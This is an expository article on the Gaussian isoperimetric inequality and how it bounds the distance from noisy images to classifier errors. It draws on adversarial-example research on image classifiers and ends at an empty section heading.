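# The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality and the link between errors in random noise and adversarial examples

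## Random noise, adversarial examples and distance in high dimensions

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality is a theorem in probability theory. If points drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution land in some set even occasionally, the theorem limits how far a typical point can be from that set. In machine learning, it links two kinds of mistake made by image classifiers, which are programs that assign labels such as "cat" or "aeroplane" to pictures. The first kind occurs on pictures with random noise, like the grain of a photograph taken in poor light. The second occurs on adversarial examples, which are pictures the classifier gets wrong even though they differ so little from a correctly classified picture that a person may see no change.

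For some years, errors in random noise and adversarial examples looked like separate problems. Networks that tolerate a good deal of random noise fail under adversarial perturbations many times smaller, and researchers proposed various peculiarities of neural networks to explain this. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued that adversarial examples lie at about the distance one should expect from how often networks err in noise, so no such peculiarity is needed. Their geometric argument depends on how distance behaves in spaces with thousands of dimensions.

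### Pictures as points

A digital picture is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. The pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, measure 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. Each picture is therefore a point in a space of n = 3,072 dimensions. For pictures from the larger ImageNet collection, at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels, n is 150,528. A classifier assigns a label to every point in such a space, including the vast majority that look like television static.

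The error set, E, consists of all the points that the classifier gets wrong. The classifier gets a noisy or slightly altered picture wrong if it gives it a label other than the original's, assuming the change has not affected what the picture shows.

The ℓ2, or Euclidean, distance between two pictures is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change in any single coordinate. The two can differ greatly. Shifting every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255, which is eight steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale, gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.03 and an ℓ2 distance of 1.74. Changing only one value, from 0 to 1, gives a distance of 1 on both measures. "Distance" without a qualifier means ℓ2.

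A clean input x₀ is an original picture that the classifier labels correctly. Adding an independent Gaussian random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to each coordinate of x₀ gives a noisy point, and σ is called the noise scale. The noise error rate, μ, is the probability that a noisy point falls in E. Anyone with access to the classifier can estimate μ by drawing a thousand noisy points and computing the fraction that it mislabels.

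The distance to the nearest error, d(x₀, E), is the length of the shortest perturbation that moves x₀ into E. It depends only on the closest point of E, even if the region of E around that point is tiny, whereas μ is an average that depends on how much of the surroundings E fills. Ford and colleagues base their two measures of robustness on these quantities. "Corruption robustness" is the probability that a randomly corrupted picture is not an error, and "adversarial robustness" is the share of clean pictures whose nearest error is farther away than a chosen ε.

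### The first reports

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Given a picture and a wrong label, they looked for the smallest perturbation that would make the network output that label while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard, so they approximated it by minimising a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the network's loss for the wrong label (a number that falls as the network's output moves towards that label). For every network they studied and every picture they tried, they found an altered version that was hard to tell from the original and that the network got wrong.

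Szegedy and colleagues also compared adversarial perturbations with random noise. The clearest figures come from two small networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with n = 784, that made no mistakes on their training images. They measured the size of a perturbation as the root-mean-square change per pixel, which is directly comparable to σ. Multiplying this by √784 = 28 gives the perturbation's ℓ2 length.

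| Perturbation of the training pictures | Change per pixel | ℓ2 length | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised against the network | 0.058 and 0.065 | 1.6 and 1.8 | 100% on both networks |
| Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 2.8 | 0% on both networks |
| Gaussian noise | 0.3 | 8.4 | 5% and 4.3% |

At σ = 1 the digits were hardly readable, but about half of them still got the right label. Three similar networks were also tested on pictures they had not been trained on. Their error rates were about 2% without noise and rose only to between 2.2% and 2.6% with noise at σ = 0.06, roughly the size of the optimised perturbations.

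Errors lie close to almost every picture, yet they hardly ever occur by chance. Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that this might be because errors are spread out like the rational numbers among the reals, so that a randomly chosen point is extremely unlikely to be an error, but there is an error near every point.

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) rejected that explanation and offered a simpler one in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Suppose a classifier computes a score w·x, a weighted sum of the n pixel values. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the most damaging perturbation moves each pixel by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The score then shifts by εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. This shift grows in proportion to n while the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε, so in an image with thousands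 of pixels, changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the score.

Goodfellow and colleagues conjectured that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same method to work on them, and used this idea to design an attack called the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels once, then changes every pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images; with ε = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, another misclassified 87.15%. Moving further in the same direction kept producing errors over long, continuous ranges, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets. They also noted that random noise with zero mean has no effect, on average, on a fixed weighted sum, because its positive and negative contributions cancel.

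*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenged the linear explanation. It computed the exact behavior of networks along the lines that the fast gradient sign method follows, and found that these lines cross many linear pieces, more than lines in random directions do. This contradicts the premise that the network behaves as a single linear function around each picture. That is one reason an argument that assumes nothing about the network's inner workings is attractive.

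Later experiments also found that image classifiers often tolerate random perturbations much larger than the adversarial ones that fool them, though this tolerance has limits and varies with the network. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023), Sutton, Zhou and colleagues tried 2,000 random perturbations on each picture for which a gradient-based attack had succeeded. On ImageNet, random perturbations up to ten times as long as the successful attack fooled the ResNet50 network on only 2.5% of the pictures, even when one success in 2,000 tries was enough to count. On CIFAR-10, with networks that each separated two classes, perturbations up to five times as long succeeded on 2.6% of the test pictures, but those up to ten times as long succeeded on 41%. In *HOLE* (2025), noise at σ = 0.1 cut the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 89.5% to 63.0%, while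 a vision transformer, a newer design, still reached 91.5%. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) reports that vision transformers are nevertheless vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

### The length and direction of Gaussian noise

In high dimensions, almost no noisy points sit close to the clean input, even though the bell curve is highest at zero. The squared length of the noise is a sum of n independent squares, each averaging σ², so it averages nσ². With thousands of terms, the high and low values nearly cancel, so the length is almost always close to σ√n. At σ = 0.1 and n = 3,072, σ√n is 5.54.

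The spread around this value does not grow with the dimension. *Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data* (Wegner, 2021) proves that for σ = 1 the average length differs from √n by at most 1/√n and the variance of the length never exceeds 2. In a simulation with a million dimensions, the lengths of 100 random points had an average of 1000.03 and a variance of 0.44. For CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.1, a tail bound in *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) implies that fewer than one in two million noisy points lies less than 4.95 or more than 6.08 from x₀. The noisy points form a thin shell around the clean input. The probability density is highest at the centre, but the region around it has so little volume that almost no points fall there.

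In a high-dimensional space, random noise is also nearly perpendicular to any direction chosen before the noise is drawn, such as the direction from x₀ to its nearest error. The component of the noise along that direction is a Gaussian random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, whatever the value of n. At σ = 0.1, a perturbation of length 5.54 therefore typically moves only about 0.1 along that direction, forwards or backwards, so the angle between the two is usually within about a degree of 90°.

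Geometrically, the same fact means that almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its equator, wherever the poles are placed. By the estimate in *Mathematics of Data Science*, in 3,072 dimensions a slab extending a tenth of the radius to either side of the equator contains all but about two millionths of the ball's volume.

To turn such statements into probabilities, we use the function Φ, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) is at most t. For example, Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(−1) ≈ 0.16 and Φ(−2.33) ≈ 0.01. The inverse function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability back to the corresponding t, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.01) ≈ −2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.001) ≈ −3.09. It is negative for any probability below one half.

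The noise has standard deviation σ along any fixed direction, so it moves a point more than t in that direction with probability Φ(−t/σ). At σ = 0.1, one draw in a hundred moves the point more than 0.23 and one in a thousand moves it more than 0.31, so the distance grows by only a third when the probability falls tenfold.

### Searching for the nearest error

Sampling is enough to estimate μ. The distance to the nearest error is much harder to compute, because finding it exactly for a neural network is NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves such problems efficiently in every case. Researchers instead search for close errors, most often with projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied in detail in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. PGD starts at or near x₀ and computes the gradient of the loss for the correct label with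 respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which a small change to the picture increases the loss fastest. It takes a short step in that direction. If the step leaves the permitted region, such as a ball of radius ε around x₀, PGD moves the point back to the nearest place inside. It repeats this cycle, often for a hundred steps or more, and often from several random starting points.

If PGD finds an error at distance 0.3, the nearest error is at most 0.3 away. PGD can miss a closer one because the loss has many separate peaks within the permitted region, and following the gradient can lead to the wrong peak. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This suggests that much better peaks are hard to reach with gradients, though they acknowledge that isolated ones may exist. The estimate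 also depends on whether the attack targets a particular wrong label. For one ImageNet picture of a panda, Ford and colleagues found an error at distance 0.189 when they steered PGD towards one chosen wrong label, and another at 0.024 when they accepted any wrong label, so the first distance was a loose upper bound on the distance to the nearest error.

Ford and colleagues conclude from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality that if a classifier errs on even a small share of the noisy copies of a picture, at least half of those copies lie far closer to an error than to the clean picture. This holds whatever the shape of the error set. For the distance from the clean picture to the nearest error, they rely on measurements. In the networks they tested, that distance was roughly what it would be for a flat boundary with the same noise error rate.

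## The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality and the bound it gives

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality descends from a much older result about the plane. Of all plane regions with a given area, the disc has the shortest perimeter. The name "isoperimetric" (of equal perimeter) comes from the equivalent problem of finding the shape that encloses the most area with a given perimeter. Ledoux (1994), in *Isoperimetry and Gaussian Analysis*, counts the planar result, at least for convex regions, among the oldest statements in mathematics.

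### Perimeter and enlargement

The same result has a less familiar form that replaces perimeter with distance. The ε-enlargement of a set E, written E_ε, consists of all points within distance ε of E. Enlarging a region of the plane adds a band of width ε along its edge. When ε is small, the area of the band divided by ε is close to the perimeter, and the limit of this ratio serves as the definition of perimeter for irregular sets. In terms of enlargements, if E has area A, then

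area(E_ε) ≥ A + 2ε√(πA) + πε²,

with equality for a disc. A square of area 1 has perimeter 4, and enlarging it by 0.1 gives an area of 1.431. A disc of area 1 has perimeter 3.54 and grows only to 1.386.

In n dimensions, balls replace discs, and the proof is short given the Brunn–Minkowski inequality. For two sets A and B, let A + B be the set of all sums of a point in A and a point in B. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality is vol(A + B)^(1/n) ≥ vol(A)^(1/n) + vol(B)^(1/n). The enlargement E_ε is the sum of E and a ball of radius ε. So if E has the same volume as a ball of radius r, then E_ε has at least the volume of a ball of radius r + ε.

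### From area to probability

The Gaussian version measures a set E by the probability γ(E) that a random point z lands in it, where z is a point in n-dimensional space whose coordinates are independent standard normal numbers. The problem is to find the set with the smallest γ(E_ε) among all sets with the same γ(E).

Position now matters as well as shape, because points are denser near the centre. On a line, the interval from −0.0125 to 0.0125 has probability 1%, and so does the half-line below −2.33. Extending each set by 0.1 at each edge raises the interval's probability to 9.0% but the half-line's only to 1.3%. The half-line gains less because it has only one edge, which lies where few points fall.

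Half-lines are the one-dimensional case of half-spaces, where a half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The theorem is that half-spaces have the smallest enlargements in every dimension. Let E be any set with a well-defined probability, and let a be the number for which γ(E) = Φ(a). Then, for every ε ≥ 0,

γ(E_ε) ≥ Φ(a + ε),

with equality when E is a half-space. The equality is easy to check. The half-space of points whose first coordinate is at most a has probability Φ(a), and enlarging it by ε moves its boundary to a + ε. The hard part is that no other set does better. E may be one piece or a million, smooth or jagged, and the inequality still holds.

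Sudakov and Tsirel'son (1974) proved the theorem in *Extremal properties of semi-spaces for spherically symmetrical measures*, written in Russian. Borell (1975) proved it independently in *The Brunn-Minkowski Inequality in Gauss Space* and applied it to the probability that Brownian motion, a continuous random walk, hits a given set. According to Ledoux, the two proofs are the same.

### The proof through high-dimensional spheres

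The proof starts from a result about the surface of a sphere. In the late 1940s Paul Lévy and Erhard Schmidt showed that caps have the smallest enlargements among all subsets of a given area. A cap is the part of the surface that lies in a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat cut.

Spheres and Gaussian distributions are closely related, because the length of a Gaussian vector barely varies in high dimensions. If we choose a point uniformly on a sphere of radius √N in N + 1 dimensions, the distribution of its first n coordinates approaches the standard Gaussian as N grows with n fixed. Ledoux gives an argument for this that he credits to J. Rosiński. He draws N + 1 standard normal numbers and rescales the list to length √N. A Gaussian vector is equally likely to point in any direction, so the rescaled point is uniform on the sphere. The original length was already close to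 √N, so rescaling barely changes the first n coordinates, and they remain nearly Gaussian. Mathematicians call this result Poincaré's lemma, although Ledoux notes that it does not seem to be Poincaré's. In the summary of his paper, Borell credits H. P. McKean with the underlying idea of treating a Gaussian distribution as the uniform distribution on an infinite-dimensional sphere of infinite radius.

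Let E be a set in n dimensions with γ(E) = Φ(a), and let b be slightly less than a. Lift E to the sphere by taking all points on the surface whose first n coordinates form a point of E, and compare this lifted set with the cap of points whose first coordinate is at most b. As N grows, the fractions of the surface covered by the lifted set and the cap approach Φ(a) and Φ(b), respectively. Since Φ(b) < Φ(a), the lifted set is larger than the cap for large enough N. By the result of Lévy and Schmidt, its enlargement then covers at least as much of the surface as the enlargement of the cap.

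Dropping coordinates to return to n dimensions never makes two points farther apart, so every surface point within ε of the lifted set projects into E_ε. Enlarging the cap by ε, measured along the surface, moves its edge from b to almost b + ε. The shift gets closer to ε as N grows, because a larger sphere is flatter. With b = −2.33 and ε = 1, the edge moves by 0.983 when N = 100 and by 0.9998 when N = 10,000. As N goes to infinity, this gives γ(E_ε) ≥ Φ(b + ε), and since b can be as close to a as we like, the theorem follows.

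### Proofs without spheres

In the early 1980s Antoine Ehrhard found a proof that stays in Gaussian space and rearranges sets step by step into half-spaces. He also proved a Gaussian counterpart of the Brunn–Minkowski inequality. In the form given by Latała, in *On Some Inequalities for Gaussian Measures*, it applies to any two sets A and B of which at least one is convex, and to any λ between 0 and 1:

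Φ⁻¹(γ(λA + (1−λ)B)) ≥ λΦ⁻¹(γ(A)) + (1−λ)Φ⁻¹(γ(B)).

The isoperimetric inequality follows from taking A to be E scaled by 1/λ, and B to be a ball of radius ε/(1−λ) around the origin. Then λA + (1−λ)B is E_ε. As λ approaches 1, the first term on the right tends to Φ⁻¹(γ(E)) and the second to ε.

A third approach uses perimeters. The Gaussian perimeter of E is the rate at which γ(E_ε) starts to grow as ε increases from 0. For a half-space of probability p, this rate is I(p) = φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the bell curve, the derivative of Φ. For example, I(0.5) = 0.399 and I(0.01) = 0.027. The theorem is equivalent to saying that every set of probability p has Gaussian perimeter at least I(p). Letting ε shrink to zero in the theorem gives the perimeter bound. Conversely, a large enlargement can be built from many tiny ones. At every stage the probability grows at a rate of at least I of its current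 value, so it stays on or above the curve Φ(a + ε), which grows at exactly that rate. Bobkov (1996) makes this argument precise in *A Functional Form of the Isoperimetric Inequality for the Gaussian Measure*.

A year later Bobkov (1997), in *An Isoperimetric Inequality on the Discrete Cube*, gave an elementary proof by replacing sets with functions. For a sufficiently smooth function f with values between 0 and 1, his inequality is

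I(mean of f) ≤ mean of √(I(f)² + |∇f|²),

where the means are over the Gaussian distribution and |∇f| is the steepness of f. Suppose f equals 1 on a set E and drops sharply to 0 just outside it. Since I(0) = I(1) = 0, almost nothing is left on the right except the average steepness, which approaches the perimeter of E as the drop becomes sharper. The inequality for functions therefore contains the one for sets, and it has the advantage that Bobkov could build it up from a single coin toss. He first showed that, for any p and q between 0 and 1,

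I((p+q)/2) ≤ ½√(I(p)² + ((p−q)/2)²) + ½√(I(q)² + ((p−q)/2)²).

This is the case in which f depends on one toss and takes the values p and q. Adding one toss at a time extends the inequality to functions of any number of tosses. By the central limit theorem, suitably scaled sums of many tosses behave like Gaussian numbers, which gives the Gaussian version. O'Donnell (2014), in *Social choice, computational complexity, Gaussian geometry, and Boolean functions*, explains that the function I works here because it satisfies I·I″ = −1, which makes the leading terms on the two sides cancel when p and q are close. He credits Ehrhard with first noticing the functional form. *Isoperimetric and stable sets for log-concave perturbations of Gaussian measures* (2014) lists other proofs, including a variational proof by Morgan and one by Bakry and Ledoux that follows a function as random diffusion smooths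 it.

### Distances from noisy points to errors

Noise around a picture differs from the standard Gaussian only in its centre and scale. A noisy point is x₀ + σz, where x₀ is the clean input. If we subtract x₀ from every point and divide by σ, all distances shrink by a factor of σ and the error set becomes a set of standard Gaussian probability μ. In the theorem, a is then Φ⁻¹(μ), and an enlargement by ε becomes one by ε/σ. This gives

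share of noisy points within ε of an error ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ).

Ford and colleagues use the special case of the median, the distance within which half of the noisy points have an error. When μ is below one half, the right-hand side reaches Φ(0) = ½ at ε = −σΦ⁻¹(μ). Hence

median distance from a noisy point to the nearest error ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

When μ is one half or more, at least half of the noisy points are errors already, so the median distance is zero.

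Suppose σ = 0.1 and the classifier errs on 1% of the noisy copies of a picture. Then Φ⁻¹(μ) = −2.33, and the inequality gives the following minimum shares.

| Distance ε | Noisy points with an error within ε |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.1 | at least 9% |
| 0.2 | at least 37% |
| 0.233 | at least 50% |
| 0.3 | at least 75% |
| 0.4 | at least 95% |
| 0.5 | at least 99.6% |

Random noise at σ = 0.1 has length 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 picture, about 24 times the median bound of 0.233. A perturbation of length 0.233, spread evenly over the picture's 3,072 values, changes each value by 0.0042, or about one step on the 256-step brightness scale. The noise typically changes each value by about 25 steps.

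These shares include the 1% of noisy points that are errors themselves, but leaving them out makes little difference. At least 49.5% of the noisy points that the classifier gets right lie within 0.233 of an error, so each of these has an adversarial example close by.

The bound grows very slowly as the noise error rate falls. The last column of the next table gives the distance within which at least 95% of noisy points have an error. This distance is always 1.64σ more than the median bound.

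| Noise error rate μ | Bound on the median distance | The same at σ = 0.1 | Bound for 95% of noisy points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28σ | 0.128 | 2.93σ |
| 1% | 2.33σ | 0.233 | 3.97σ |
| 0.1% | 3.09σ | 0.309 | 4.74σ |
| One in a million | 4.75σ | 0.475 | 6.40σ |

Reducing the error rate from one in ten to one in a million, a factor of 100,000, raises the median bound less than fourfold. To double the bound from its value at a 1% error rate, a classifier would have to err about 6,000 times less often. The bound grows this slowly because the Gaussian tail falls off roughly like exp(−t²/2), so t grows only like the square root of the logarithm of 1/μ.

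Ford and colleagues calculate that on ImageNet, even with very strong noise (σ = 0.6), the bound allows a median distance above 5 only if the noise error rate is below 10⁻¹⁵. (The formula puts the exact threshold near 4 × 10⁻¹⁷.) A perturbation of length 5 is hard to see in an ImageNet picture. When they searched for perturbations up to that length that most reduced SSIM, a standard measure of visual similarity, the pictures still looked almost unchanged. A classifier would therefore need a near-zero error rate in heavy noise to have no errors within this distance of most noisy pictures.

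The error rate μ must be the rate for a single picture, not an average over many, because the theorem concerns one Gaussian distribution, centred on that picture. If a classifier errs on 2% of the noisy copies of one picture and on none of the copies of another, its average rate is 1%, but the inequality gives no bound for the second picture.

### Why the number of pixels does not appear

Neither formula contains n. Only the direction perpendicular to a half-space's boundary matters, so the probabilities of the half-space and its enlargements are one-dimensional calculations. Since half-spaces are the extreme case, the bound they set for all other sets doesn't depend on n either. The proof uses a sphere of growing dimension N, but N is an auxiliary number that goes to infinity whatever the size of the image.

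The dimension n matters when we compare the bound with the length of the noise, σ√n. At σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, the median bound is 0.233 in every dimension. The noise has length 2.8 for an MNIST digit, 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 38.8 for an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels, so the bound is 8%, 4% and 0.6% of the noise length, respectively. The ratio falls because the noisy copies of a larger picture are much farther from the clean input, while the bound on their median distance to the nearest error stays the same.

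This is an example of concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional distributions, almost every point lies close to any set whose probability is not negligible. Two independent noisy copies of the same CIFAR-10 picture at σ = 0.1 are typically 7.84 apart. But for any set that contains half of the noisy copies, at least 99.87% of all the copies lie within 0.3 of the set.

The exact form of the theorem matters for error sets as small as those of good classifiers. Bobkov describes a cruder concentration inequality, derived from other properties of the Gaussian, that can replace the exact one in many applications. For a set of probability p, it guarantees that γ(E_ε) ≥ 1 − exp(−(ε − c)²/2) when ε is at least c = √((1−p)/p). For p = 1%, c is 9.95, and the cruder inequality guarantees only that half of the points are within 11.1σ of the set, while the isoperimetric inequality guarantees that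 half are within 2.33σ.

The formula also depends on the noise being Gaussian. Suppose the noise coordinates are independent draws from the same distribution. Bobkov and Houdré (1996), in *Characterization of Gaussian measures by the isoperimetric property of half-spaces*, proved that if half-spaces that limit a single coordinate are always optimal in two or more dimensions, then that distribution must be Gaussian. With other pixel noise, some sets can have smaller enlargements than these half-spaces, so the formula cannot be adapted just by replacing Φ with the new distribution's cumulative distribution function.

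### Why a half-space is the most robust error set

A classifier's error rate in noise fixes the probability of its error set but not the set's shape. The fewest noisy points lie within a given distance of an error when enlarging the set by that distance gives it the smallest possible probability. By the theorem, the same half-space achieves this at every distance. A linear classifier that separates two classes has a half-space as its error set, and −σΦ⁻¹(μ) is then also the exact distance from the clean input to the nearest error.

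Error sets of other shapes with the same error rate leave noisy points closer to errors. The median distances in this table, for μ = 1% in 3,072 dimensions, follow directly from the normal distribution.

| Error set | Median distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| One half-space | 2.33σ |
| Two half-spaces facing each other, with 0.5% each | 1.90σ |
| 3,072 half-spaces, one for each coordinate | 1.00σ |

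The last set shows why dividing up the errors makes matters worse. Each of its half-spaces has a probability of only about 3.3 in a million and begins 4.51σ from the centre of the noise. The density rises steeply towards the centre this far out in the tail. Moving one of these boundaries inwards by σ multiplies the probability behind it by 69, whereas the same move multiplies the probability of a single 1% half-space by 9. Many small error regions therefore have more probability close to them than one large region of the same total probability.

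In two or more dimensions, half-spaces are the only sets that attain the minimum perimeter, ignoring sets of probability 0 or 1 and changes too small to affect any probability. *The Anisotropic Gaussian Isoperimetric Inequality and Ehrhard Symmetrization* (2023) cites a proof of this by Cianchi, Fusco, Maggi and Pratelli. *Robust dimension free isoperimetry in Gaussian space* (2012) shows that a set that almost attains the minimum must be close to some half-space, with a margin that does not depend on the dimension.

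The inequality gives an upper bound on the median distance whenever noise produces errors at a positive rate, however finely those errors are scattered. It would give no bound if errors were scattered like the rational numbers, as Szegedy and colleagues first suggested they were, because the rationals have probability zero under a Gaussian distribution and Φ⁻¹(0) is −∞.

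## Why random sampling misses errors that gradients find

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality limits how far noisy points lie from the error set, but not how far the clean input at the centre of the noise lies from it. For a linear classifier, a short calculation gives the exact distance from the clean input to the nearest error and explains why random noise almost never lands on errors that close.

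### The exact distance for a linear classifier

Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels using the score f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of n weights and b is a constant. If a positive score gives the correct label, then f(x₀) is positive, and the error set E consists of the points where the score is zero or negative.

Adding a perturbation r changes the score by w·r. Of all perturbations of a given length, the one pointing directly against w lowers the score most, by ‖w‖ per unit of length, where ‖w‖ is the length of w as a vector. The score must fall by f(x₀) to reach zero, so

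d(x₀, E) = f(x₀)/‖w‖.

Gaussian noise changes the score by a weighted sum of n independent Gaussian numbers. This sum is itself Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ‖w‖. The noisy point is an error if the sum is −f(x₀) or lower, which happens with probability

μ = Φ(−f(x₀)/(σ‖w‖)) = Φ(−d(x₀, E)/σ).

Solving for the distance gives

d(x₀, E) = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

This is the same expression as the isoperimetric bound on the median distance from a noisy point. The two agree because noise is as likely to move a point towards a flat boundary as away from it, so the median distance from a noisy point to the boundary equals the distance from x₀. With more than two labels, each wrong label has its own flat boundary, and the formula holds for each one, with μ as the probability that the wrong label outscores the correct one.

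With a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.233 from the clean input, while a typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is more than 20 times as far away. Ford and colleagues point out that in three dimensions a typical noisy point would be only 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error.

### What happens when the noise shrinks

Using smaller noise makes a random search for the error at 0.233 far less effective, even though large noise goes well past that distance. The next table shows this by changing only the noise scale for the same classifier and picture.

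| Noise scale σ | Typical noise length | Distance to the boundary | Noise error rate μ | Average samples per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.54 | 2.33σ | 1% | 100 |
| 0.05 | 2.77 | 4.65σ | 1.6 in a million | 610,000 |
| 0.025 | 1.39 | 9.31σ | 7 × 10⁻²¹ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |

A computer that classified a million noisy pictures per second would need less than a second, on average, to find an error at σ = 0.05. At σ = 0.025 it would need nearly five million years, even though the typical noise is still six times as long as the shortest perturbation that causes an error. At σ = 0.0042, where the typical noise is only as long as that perturbation, the error rate would be about 10⁻⁶⁶⁹.

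The error rate falls this fast because it behaves roughly like exp(−d²/2σ²), so halving σ multiplies the exponent by four. Noise of length 1.39 crosses the boundary only if about 1/6 of its length lies along one particular direction. In 3,072 dimensions, the share along any given direction is usually about 1/55.

Finding no errors in small noise is therefore weak evidence of safety. If the tester draws a million noisy points at σ = 0.025 and sees no errors, the error rate μ is below about three in a million, at 95% confidence. Even if the tester knows that the boundary is flat, this shows only that the nearest error is more than 0.11 away.

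### What one gradient adds

For a linear classifier, a single gradient gives the exact direction of the nearest error. The loss depends on the pixels only through the score, so by the chain rule its gradient is a multiple of the weight vector w. The loss for the correct label rises as the score falls, so the gradient points opposite to w, along the shortest route to the boundary. Sutton and colleagues prove this for any differentiable loss that increases with the size of the classifier's mistake.

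The tester then only has to find the length of the step. If the tester knows that it is below 1, a binary search finds it to within 0.001 in ten classifications. With one gradient and ten classifications, the tester can therefore find an error that random sampling at σ = 0.025 would take about 10²⁰ tries to hit.

The gradient is much more useful than a random trial because it contains n numbers, one for the effect of each pixel value on the score. A tester who could see only the score could still recover these numbers by changing one pixel value at a time, which takes 3,073 evaluations for a CIFAR-10 picture. Adversarial examples are hard to find only when a search draws whole perturbations at random and doesn't use earlier results to choose the next one.

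Averaging enough random errors also reveals the direction towards the boundary. Ford and colleagues did this for one CIFAR-10 picture at σ = 0.05, where the network misclassified about 1.7% of noisy copies. A typical noisy copy was 2.77 from the picture, but the average of many random errors was itself an error, only 0.33 away. PGD found an error at 0.12, and the formula for a flat boundary gives a distance of 0.106. Averaging works because all the errors share a small component towards the boundary, while their components in other directions mostly cancel.

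### Is noise a useful test?

Sutton and colleagues conclude that random noise is an inefficient way to detect adversarial examples. Their first theorem concerns a point at distance ε from a flat boundary. If we draw a perturbation uniformly from a ball of radius δ around the point, with δ at least ε, the probability that it crosses the boundary is at most

½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

The part of the ball beyond the boundary fits inside half of a smaller ball of radius √(δ² − ε²), so its share of the original ball's volume is at most half the ratio of the two balls' volumes. For δ = 10ε, the smaller ball has 99.5% of the larger one's radius, but in 3,072 dimensions it has only two ten-millionths of the volume. Since the bound falls exponentially with the dimension n, a random search would need exponentially many samples to find a single error.

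Ford and colleagues, however, recommend noise as a check on proposed defences. Some published defences seemed to work only because they made gradients vanish, which stopped standard attacks from finding errors that were still there. These defences did not make models more robust to Gaussian noise, so a simple noise test would have exposed them.

The two conclusions are compatible because, as n grows, Sutton and colleagues fix the total length of the perturbation, while Ford and colleagues fix its size per coordinate. The next table applies both conventions to a flat boundary at distance 0.233.

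| Pictures | n | Crossing probability, perturbations up to 2.33 long | Crossing probability, Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | at most 1% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | at most one in ten million | 1% |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | at most about 10⁻³²⁹ | 1% |

If the total length stays at 2.33, the noise per coordinate must shrink as n grows, from 0.083 for MNIST to 0.006 for ImageNet. Noise with a fixed σ instead grows in length like σ√n. Setting δ = σ√n in the theorem of Sutton and colleagues turns their bound into

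½(1 − ε²/(σ²n))^(n/2) ≈ ½exp(−ε²/2σ²),

which no longer depends on n. For ε = 0.233 and σ = 0.1, it is 3.3%, in line with the exact value of 1%. Sutton and colleagues themselves note that perturbations with a fixed maximum change per pixel have an ℓ2 length that grows like √n, and that this affects their result.

Noise works as a test if it is strong enough to produce errors at a measurable rate. The tester can then calculate the distance to the boundary from that rate, without sampling a point near the closest error. For example, ten errors in 1,000 samples at σ = 0.1 imply a true error rate between about 0.5% and 1.8%. If the boundary is flat, the nearest error must then be between 0.21 and 0.26 away. The estimate is precise because the distance changes slowly with the error rate μ, but it depends on the boundary being nearly flat between the region the noise reaches and the region close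 to the picture.

Sutton and colleagues also prove that high accuracy, closeness to errors and tolerance of random perturbations can occur together across a whole set of data. In their basic model, the points of two classes come from two balls of radius 1 whose centres are 2ε apart, and the classifier's boundary is the plane halfway between them. If the points are spread evenly through each ball, with ε = 0.05 and n as large as for ImageNet, then

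- the classifier gets almost every point right;
- almost every point is within 0.1 of an error;
- random perturbations up to 2.5 long cause errors with a probability of at most about two in ten million.

These results also hold for boundaries that bend, as long as their slope relative to a plane is small enough. For perturbations ten times as long as the distance to the boundary, the slope must stay below about one in ten.

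The gap between random and adversarial perturbations disappears if the classes touch. Sutton and colleagues show this with a ball cut into two halves, each of which is a class. When the dimension n is high, almost all points lie within a distance of order 1/√n of the cut, and a random perturbation of fixed length moves a point towards or away from the cut by a similar amount. Both distances shrink at the same rate as n grows, so the chance of an error does not tend to zero. For random perturbations as long as the ball's radius, it approaches one in four. If a gap of fixed width separates the two halves, the chance again falls exponentially with n. A fixed margin between the data and the boundary makes a classifier safer, but it also makes the remaining weaknesses harder to find with random perturbations of a fixed length.

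A similar contrast appears in linear regression with Gaussian data, where the aim is to predict a number instead of a label. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), the extra error from random perturbations vanishes as the dimension grows, while the extra error from adversarial ones does not.

### Partly random searches

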